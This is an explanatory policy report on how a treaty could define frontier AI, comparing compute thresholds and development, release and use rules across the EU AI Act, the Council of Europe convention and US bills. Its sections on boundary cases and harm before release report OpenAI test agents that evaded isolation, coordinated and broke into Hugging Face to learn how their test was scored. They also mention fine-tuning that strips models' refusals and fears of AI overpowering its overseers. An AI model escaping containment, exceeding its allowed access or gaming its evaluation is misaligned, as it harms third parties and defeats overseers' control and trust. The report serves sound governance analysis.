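# Defining frontier AI systems in an international treaty: compute thresholds, capability criteria, and duties on development or deployment

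## What a treaty has to identify, and how frontier systems are made

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, answer questions in medicine and law, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers and campaigners have proposed an international treaty that would limit how companies and states build such systems, or at least require them to report and test what they build. The proposals differ over what to forbid, but all need a scope clause, which sets out the systems, activities or actors that the treaty's duties apply to.

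A treaty needs a definition of frontier AI that two governments would apply in the same way even if they distrust each other. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, borrows a British government definition from 2023: general-purpose models "matching or exceeding the capabilities of today's most advanced models". Most readers will know roughly what that means, but an inspector could not apply it. The most advanced models change every few months, and the definition gives no way to rank a model that is better than its rivals at programming but worse at biology. Which definitions would work better depends on how developers make these systems.

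### From chips to users

To build a frontier model, a developer first buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips and houses them in data centres with the power, cooling and fast connections needed to run them as one machine. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which can perform about 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI work.

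Pre-training comes next. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. The developer feeds it text split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model predicts each next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. After weeks or months of training on trillions of tokens, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

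In post-training, the developer makes the pretrained model more useful by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and large sets of mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Much of a current model's skill at long reasoning and at using software tools comes from post-training, which once used a tiny share of the computing and now uses far more.

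The developer then tests the model, though in practice testing starts during training, on saved snapshots. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding security holes in software or helping with a laboratory procedure. The score depends on the test conditions, since the same model does better with a good prompt, tools and more time to work.

Before releasing a model, the developer uses it internally, a stage called internal deployment. Engineers have it write code and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. This stage can last weeks or months, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. The developer then releases the model in one of two main ways. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which it can later withdraw, or it can publish the parameters for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Finally, organizations such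 as hospitals, police forces and recruitment firms add their own instructions and data, may train the model a little further, and build it into products. One model can be used in thousands of such settings.

These stages do not always happen in this order. Developers return to post-training after release and ship the result as a new version. They also use finished models to produce training material for other models. This is called distillation when a weaker model learns from a stronger one's outputs. A treaty that attaches duties to "training" or "release" therefore has to specify which event counts.

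Engineers measure the computing in all these stages in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to set the parameters. Inference means running the trained model, and every answer uses some inference compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs around 200 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second on a pocket calculator, without ever stopping, would need more than 6,000 years to do that many. A training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), a size the largest developers have already passed, would take the same person about 200 million times the age of the universe.

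An H100 running at its full rated speed could do the calculations for that token in a five-thousandth of a second, but would need some 3,200 years to finish the training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about a month, running at 40% of its rated speed because data has to move between the chips. The training run takes as much computation as producing 500 trillion tokens of output. Training therefore requires a huge amount of computation once, before anyone uses the model, while inference requires little per answer but adds up with every user.

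### Which systems, and from which stage

Drafters of a scope clause have to decide which systems the treaty covers and at which stage of a system's life the duties begin. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January and finishes in April. Its engineers use the model from May, and customers can buy access from August. If duties begin at release, the developer has none for the first seven months, even though its engineers use the model daily for the last three. If duties begin when training starts, inspectors can cover the whole period, but they must classify a model that does not exist yet.

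So the answer to one question limits the answers to the other. Nobody can evaluate a model in January if the developer won't finish it until April. In January, a government can learn who the developer is, how many chips it has set aside, and how much computing it plans to do. By November, the government can learn much more, including what the hospital wants the model for, but by then the developer may have published the parameters.

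Any line will also err in two directions. A scope clause is over-inclusive when it covers systems that need no control. For example, a rule based only on computing might cover a very large weather model. The clause is under-inclusive when it misses systems that do need control, such as a small model distilled from a dangerous large one. A domestic regulator can often fix either error by granting an exemption or issuing a new rule, but treaty parties have more difficulty. Over-inclusion takes up inspectors' time and gives states with growing AI industries a reason to stay out. Under-inclusion gives a rival a legal way to do what the treaty exists to prevent, and closing that loophole may require the rival's consent. If the line is a threshold, meaning a stated value of some measure, lowering it reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion, unless the measure tracks danger perfectly.

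Proposals rely on proxies because there is no direct measure of risk, meaning the chance and scale of serious harm. Capability is a proxy for risk, since a model that cannot help design a pathogen will not cause an epidemic that way. Training compute is in turn a proxy for capability, since models trained with more compute have generally been able to do more. Either proxy can fail on its own. A better training method yields the same capability from less compute, and two equally capable models can differ in risk because one developer guards its model well and the other has put the parameters on the internet. A rule based on compute is subject to both errors, but a government can apply it early, before there is any capability to measure.

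### Four tests for a criterion

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask of any proposed criterion, whether it concerns computing, test scores, the company or the purpose.

- Does it track danger? The systems above the line should be the ones that could do great harm, with few harmless ones among them and few dangerous ones below.
- Can the developer and its government know the answer before training? A duty to give notice, or to refrain, is useless if the parties discover only afterwards that it applied. The UN board describes one scheme of this kind, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing check the notice before they grant access to large amounts of it.
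- Can a rival state verify it? Washington will not take a Chinese company's word for its test results, nor Beijing an American one's. The UN board judges that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them, because methods for reading a network's inner workings are still inadequate. It thinks verification of the amount and location of computing, and of its division between training and inference, possible today or soon.
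- Does it last? Training compute for frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, by the board's account. At that pace it grows about a thousandfold in five years, and a number that singles out a handful of models when diplomats sign may describe routine work by the time legislatures ratify.

The board's optimism about verification has limits. Computing is easier to check than most things because it needs large facilities and chips from a few suppliers. Between hostile states, though, inspectors would need equipment that detects tampering, and a developer could rent capacity in a country outside the scheme. Experts disagree about whether verification can be built into the hardware. The most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others consider it impossible. A criterion can therefore be verifiable in principle well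 before anyone has the instruments to apply it.

### What governments have agreed so far

The best-known public demand for a prohibition is the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would clearly apply to development, but a developer planning a training run cannot tell in advance whether it will produce a system that fits this description, and a foreign inspector would find it even harder to tell. Several draft treaties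 try to solve this problem with numerical thresholds.

Governments have moved more slowly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. Officials held the first session in September during wider trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments came closest to an agreed text during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, but they published it in different words.

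The American version establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Neither government defined its term. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the phrase does not appear in the Chinese list.

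The American phrase is a new name for AI in general, so the mismatch matters less than it might seem. Trump introduced it after posting about his dislike of the older word, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The new name is still awkward for treaty drafters, because the signatories of the 2025 statement used "superintelligence" for a system more capable than any human, and a year later the US government was using almost the same word for the entire field, including spam filters. A scope clause that used the term without defining it could cover every AI system or none yet built.

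The incident channel has a smaller version of the same problem, because a duty to warn also needs a scope. Stan points out that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The only hint of a boundary is in the American proposal before the summit, which Stan describes as an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. A test based on consequences could work for a hotline, where the event has already happened, but a developer could not use it to determine whether a planned model needs permission.

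Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the language of a scope clause. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He named a class of systems and a stage, but he gave no measure of "advanced" and spoke of sharing methods without requiring anyone to use them.

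The meeting on 19 November added little precision. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand account of Trump's interview with NBC, reports that he said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails and had not gone into what "minimum" meant. According to the summary in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these statements, published from May to November, defines the systems it concerns.

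The two governments also disagree on where a definition should be negotiated. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's report. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing is also willing to continue the bilateral talks. The leaders next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Florida.

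## Development, deployment and use: what each kind of rule covers

A government can regulate an AI system when a developer makes it, when the developer first gives outsiders access to it, or when someone uses it for a particular purpose. Laws and official statements often group all three under the phrase "development and deployment". Asking what someone would have to do to break a rule helps show which kind it is.

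- A developer breaks a development rule by training, improving or testing a model in a way the rule forbids, or without a notice or permit that it requires. Nobody outside the company has to touch the model.
- A developer breaks a release rule by making a model available to outsiders before meeting some condition. If it keeps the model to itself, it cannot break the rule.
- A supplier or user breaks a use rule by putting a system to work in a listed setting, such as hiring or policing, against the conditions for that setting. The system's general capability makes no difference.

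People use "deployment" to mean both release and use, although a model may be released once and used thousands of times. A duty can also start at one stage but cover activity at another. For example, a rule that takes effect on release may require a developer to hand over its training records, but a developer that never releases the model would not have to provide them. A treaty's scope therefore depends mainly on which event starts each duty.

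### Rules on use

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most developed set of use rules. It bans some practices. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. The Act classes other practices as "high-risk" and allows them under conditions. These include sorting job applications, assessing evidence for the police and deciding who gets welfare benefits. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. The organisation using the system, such as an employer or police force, must assign a competent person to oversee it.

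The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but EU legislators postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

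Under these rules, a simple statistical program that learned from past hires to rank job applicants is high-risk, but a frontier model that writes marketing copy is not.

The statement on military AI that came out of the Trump-Xi meeting in November 2026 also concerns use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says it covers major decisions, such as launching strikes, and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The statement restricts what commanders may leave to a machine, whether that machine runs a basic target-recognition program or a frontier model, but no laboratory in either country would have to change what it trains. To turn the statement into a rule, negotiators would have to define a "major" decision and decide what counts as human involvement, including whether it is enough for an officer to approve hundreds of machine-selected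 targets an hour. Verification would be harder still, because an inspector would have to see how a rival's command centre works.

### Rules on release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They call it a full licensing regime and think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would test the models. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of "AI development", but the bill requires a licence for release, so a developer could train a model without one if it didn't release it.

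A release rule has to define what counts as a release. Developers often give a model to selected partners before the public, so drafters have to decide whether a model is released when the first outside tester gets it or only when it goes on general sale. They also have to decide whether each updated version is a new release. If it is, a developer that ships changes every few weeks will be applying for approval almost constantly, but otherwise a developer could get a modest model approved and then improve it a great deal without further approval.

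### Rules on development

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The Act would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limits on what goes into development, or "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models produce their successors without human direction.

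If CAISI limited an input such as training compute, a developer would know before starting how large a run it could do. Officials could not apply a limit on capability growth in advance, because they would need to compare the old model's score with the new one's, and the new model has no score until training is under way. A developer could test saved snapshots during training and stop near the limit, but this would work only if the tests caught the gains in time.

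The SAFE draft also contains release rules. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. The sponsors describe the bill in different ways. Maloy, its only Republican backer, describes a weaker release rule than the draft contains, in which companies would show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (quoted in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

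Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, CAISI could not enforce limits on capability growth until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. A third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier text from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, has "development and deployment" in its full title. None of the three bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

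The United States has already had a mild development rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models that could threaten security, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The requirement could therefore apply to a company that only planned to develop such a model.

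State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California on 8 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, describe it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing that the largest developers can use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a model's parameters. During that period, the developer could train the model further, test it, run it for safety and security work, or sell access to it, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Customers could therefore have a new model before the developer's own researchers did.

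The EU Act's separate duties on general-purpose models are harder to classify. They fall on the company that made the model, whatever its customers do with it, and have applied since August 2025. Every maker must document how it trained and tested its model, with some exemptions for openly published models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model is in this class if it is capable enough, which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training compute, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it belongs there. In making that decision, the Commission can consider the number of users, which it can count only after release.

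Some of these duties apply during training, as a development rule would, but they depend on a European release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before the training run ends. Yet the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. A company that never meant to offer its model in Europe would have none of these duties, however dangerous the model.

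### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI in general, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They did so through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says the treaty aims to make activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems, by public bodies and private companies, comply with each party's obligations on those three subjects. Article 3, which defines the treaty's scope, excludes most development, even though the word "lifecycle" suggests that development is covered.

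- Activities count only if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Public authorities, and companies acting for them, must follow the treaty's principles. For other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the same principles or deal with the risks by other means.
- A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
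- Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is outside as well, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention's origin in the Council of Europe affected how it covers the use of AI by public authorities and private actors. A human rights body asks who might be harmed by a decision, and before a system is released, it is usually impossible to identify anyone. The convention's exclusions for research and defence would leave out most of what a treaty on frontier systems would need to cover. A company or a defence ministry could train the most capable model in the world without coming under the convention. The European Commission (2025) lists the same exclusions in its proposal that the EU join. Only two provisions clearly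 still apply to research: one encourages states to set up supervised environments for testing, and the other has them exchange information, where appropriate, about risks, including those found in research.

Article 2 defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. This covers both spam filters and frontier models. The breadth does little harm because other provisions largely determine which systems face significant duties. Article 3 excludes activities that do not threaten rights, and Article 1 has states match their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. A company that runs a spam filter therefore has almost no duties. The parties can also tolerate disagreement about borderline cases. If Norway applied the treaty loosely to credit scoring, Norwegians would lose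 some protection, but Britain would be no less safe.

A treaty on AI development needs a definition that excludes nearly all AI work and is precise enough that the parties apply it the same way. When a training run starts, there is no use to examine and nobody has been affected, so the definition must determine almost alone which projects are regulated. Any project it covers may need a permit or an inspection, and under the Convention's definition the same would apply to a student training a handwriting classifier on a laptop. The parties also rely on each other's compliance for their own security. If one of them reads the definition loosely, its rival may face a system that it gave up the right to build itself.

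States began signing the Convention in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first. Signing does not yet oblige a state to apply the treaty, which enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU started ratification in 2025 with a draft decision to approve the Convention on its behalf, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*. China took no part in the negotiations. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), states that did not take part can join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and every party has to consent.

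### Five cases at the boundary

In the earlier example, the developer's engineers use a model from May, three months before customers can buy access. A release rule such as the MONITOR licence does not cover those months. A use rule covers them only if the work falls in a listed setting. If the personnel office tried the model on job applications, for example, the EU's high-risk duties would eventually apply to that use but not to the model's other uses. The Convention's coverage depends on whether giving the developer's own staff access makes a system "available for use", and lawyers could argue either side. A development rule can cover internal use, but drafters have to name it, because a rule that ends with the training run would not cover it. The SAFE draft names it by requiring tests before internal deployment, and SB 27 does so through its waiting period.

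Fine-tuning by a customer causes the opposite difficulty. A hospital that trains a model further on its own records is, strictly speaking, developing AI. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of hospital notes takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 500,000 times the hospital's total, and cost over $10 million.

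With a minimum like that, a development rule does not cover the hospital, and use rules for medicine govern what it does with the resulting model. A release rule could apply if the hospital published its version. The minimum also excludes small training runs that have large effects. Researchers have removed models' refusals to help with dangerous requests by fine-tuning on very few examples, and no practical minimum in FLOP would be low enough to cover such runs.

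It is harder to tell which kind of rule covers a model under test when the model can reach the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" as a reason for the SAFE AI Act. Rules on release do not cover an unreleased model, and rules on uses such as hiring or policing do not cover a cybersecurity test. The Convention's exception for harmful testing might apply, but a state would first have to decide that breaking into a company interferes with human rights. That is easier to argue if the intruder reads personal data than if it copies an answer key.

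A development rule covers the case directly if it treats testing as a regulated activity and sets conditions for isolating the model. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that liability could arise before release. Reporting duties can also start before release. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four triggers required no harm.

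Deployment rules offer little protection when thieves copy a model's parameters, because the developer has not chosen to release the model and the thieves are unlikely to apply for a licence. Use rules bind the thieves only in listed settings and only where a government can find them. A development rule can help prevent theft by requiring good security during training and storage, as the EU Act does for models with systemic risk. But if a treaty restricts only training, a state that steals a finished model could run it on a large scale without breaking the treaty. To close that gap, drafters would have to extend the duties to anyone who holds or runs a covered model.

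Publishing a model's parameters counts as a release and ends the Convention's exclusion for research. Use rules then apply to each hospital or police force that adopts the model, and a development rule applies again if someone trains it further on a large enough scale. Regulators have only one chance to apply a release rule, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

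## The argument for placing treaty duties on development

Existing laws on AI mostly take effect at release or use, but most people who propose a treaty on frontier systems want its duties to start during development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, makes the most detailed case. Its researchers fear that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research. Someone who rejects MIRI's forecast can still accept much of the reasoning for such a treaty, which has five premises:

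1. Some grave harms depend on whether a capability exists, whatever the setting in which people use it.
2. A model can do harm before its developer releases it.
3. A release is hard to undo, and a government can watch a few developers more easily than millions of users.
4. A state can regulate use on its own territory, but its laws cannot protect it from what others develop abroad.
5. Development leaves physical traces that a rival can check.

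### Capability and setting

A program that ranks job applicants does harm only when an employer relies on it, and a government can end the harm by telling employers to stop using it. That doesn't work for a model that could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Someone planning such an attack will ignore rules about where a model may be used, so the danger depends on whether the capability exists and who can get it.

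In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes this argument as she has heard it from people who work on AI safety. They argue that AI is getting better at programming and science, which could make very destructive attacks easier. Enough people would attempt such attacks, and current defences cannot reliably stop them, so governments must prevent widespread access to the models. Toner thinks the premises are basically right but rejects the conclusion.

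Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the claim that capability leads to harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society slowly because people had to build products and organisations had to adopt them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, they concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse relies on defence instead. Automated tools that anyone can download have searched software for flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders benefited because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. A biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make those harder to get,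 for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Building such defences takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real risk from AI-assisted hacking, and they recall that teenagers brought down major websites before early internet defences caught up. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies will always favour attackers, and that with others, defenders may lag for a while before catching up. Even a short lag could be disastrous if one attack killed millions of people. *AI is not normal technology* also replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

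The two camps also disagree about control. Scher and colleagues fear systems that would pursue their own goals and overpower anyone who tried to stop them. Such a system would be dangerous even if nobody misused it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. The premise is strongest for attacks that a small group could carry out mostly with information and computing, and for loss of control, if that is possible. It is weak for hiring, policing and medicine, where most of the harm depends on how people use the system.

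### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, using several models, at least one of them internal. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. The investigators caution that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

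Requiring isolation during testing would be a development duty, and the incident supports that duty much better than it supports a cap on the size of training runs. A supporter of use rules can agree that OpenAI needed better isolation for its test and still argue that the incident gives no reason to limit training.

A model can also speed up its developer's work on the next one while outsiders still have no access to it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in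 training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

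If the doubling is real, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute grows only at its old rate, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, to between four and nine times its earlier level. Easy improvements also run out first, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, though this figure is very uncertain.

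Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80% figure overstates AI's contribution. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments, which also speeds up progress. In the model Tadepalli uses, the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises the rate by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After counting the extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half and concludes that governments should limit research computing, much as SB 27 would in California.

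Faster research is not itself a harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The findings matter to a treaty because a rival government cares how capable a developer's best system is, and that capability can rise quickly without any release. Public models may even hide the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise steady pace. The faster trend is clear only when internal models are included.

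### Release and its alternatives

The third premise is strongest for models with published parameters, since nobody can recall them or monitor everyone who downloads them. A developer that sells access instead can start with selected users such as security teams, watch for misuse and cut off offenders. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing before deployment could give defenders more time to prepare, and they rank it among the milder interventions. Monitoring access also interferes less with legitimate work than capping training, which may keep the model from everyone rather than only from offenders. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI describes a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in which measures that act more directly on a model's capabilities tend to block more beneficial use.

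These precautions are not enough if another developer publishes an equally capable model. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* treats broad restrictions on access as a last resort, but suggests that publishing a model's parameters probably calls for a stricter approach. Staged release also does nothing about internal deployment.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They conclude that restrictions give governments little time, which they should use to build defences. A treaty supporter can conclude from the same gap that caution by one company or country is not enough. That conclusion is useful only if the other developers' governments would accept the same limits.

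### Development abroad

A government can license its own companies under national law. It needs a treaty because systems developed abroad can harm people at home in ways that national law cannot prevent. French law can protect job applicants in France whatever employers do in Brazil, but it could not stop a foreign developer from building a system that breaks into French hospitals' networks or gives a hostile army an advantage.

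Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to a pause. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

States can also protect themselves by securing their networks, controlling chip exports and threatening retaliation. They can agree to ban certain acts, such as attacks on power grids, without restricting research. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nonproliferation takes substantial resources and effort even where it partly works. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

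But each of these alternatives has a gap. A promise between governments not to attack does not bind a criminal group or prevent an accident, and retaliation deters only attackers whom the victim can identify. The premise gives a good reason to prefer a treaty on development to one on hiring or policing, but it doesn't show that governments could agree on a development treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development. The agreements the two governments announced in 2026 provide for talks and a warning channel but don't limit what either side may build.

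### Physical traces

Development is also much easier for rivals to check than use. They can inspect the chips and data centres that frontier training requires, and they can monitor the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, and they suggest interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Use is harder to check because an inspector outside a police station, for example, cannot tell whether its computers are ranking suspects or sorting email.

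But the computing needed to reach a given capability falls every year, by two-thirds according to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and about 15 in eight, even if chips did not improve, and no satellite could pick out a site that small. Sudden advances are even harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in a bomb, so a single breakthrough that made training cheap could destabilise the arrangement.

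This decline applies to a fixed level of capability. Developers have used each saving to build something better on larger clusters, so the most capable systems still come from large sites, and a treaty aimed at those systems could still rely on inspections. But a treaty meant to keep one dangerous capability out of reach would become harder to verify every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods, although they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. A new training method can fit in a few pages of text, so enforcing that restriction would depend much more on intelligence work and informants than on counting chips.

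### Stopping after a dangerous model exists

Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because acting later would require more intrusive rules. If no such system exists, inspectors can focus on preventing large training runs and let companies keep using their existing models. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, a ban on further training no longer removes the danger, so the treaty would also need controls on inference. They say the same of AI that can do much of the work of AI development, since it could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware.

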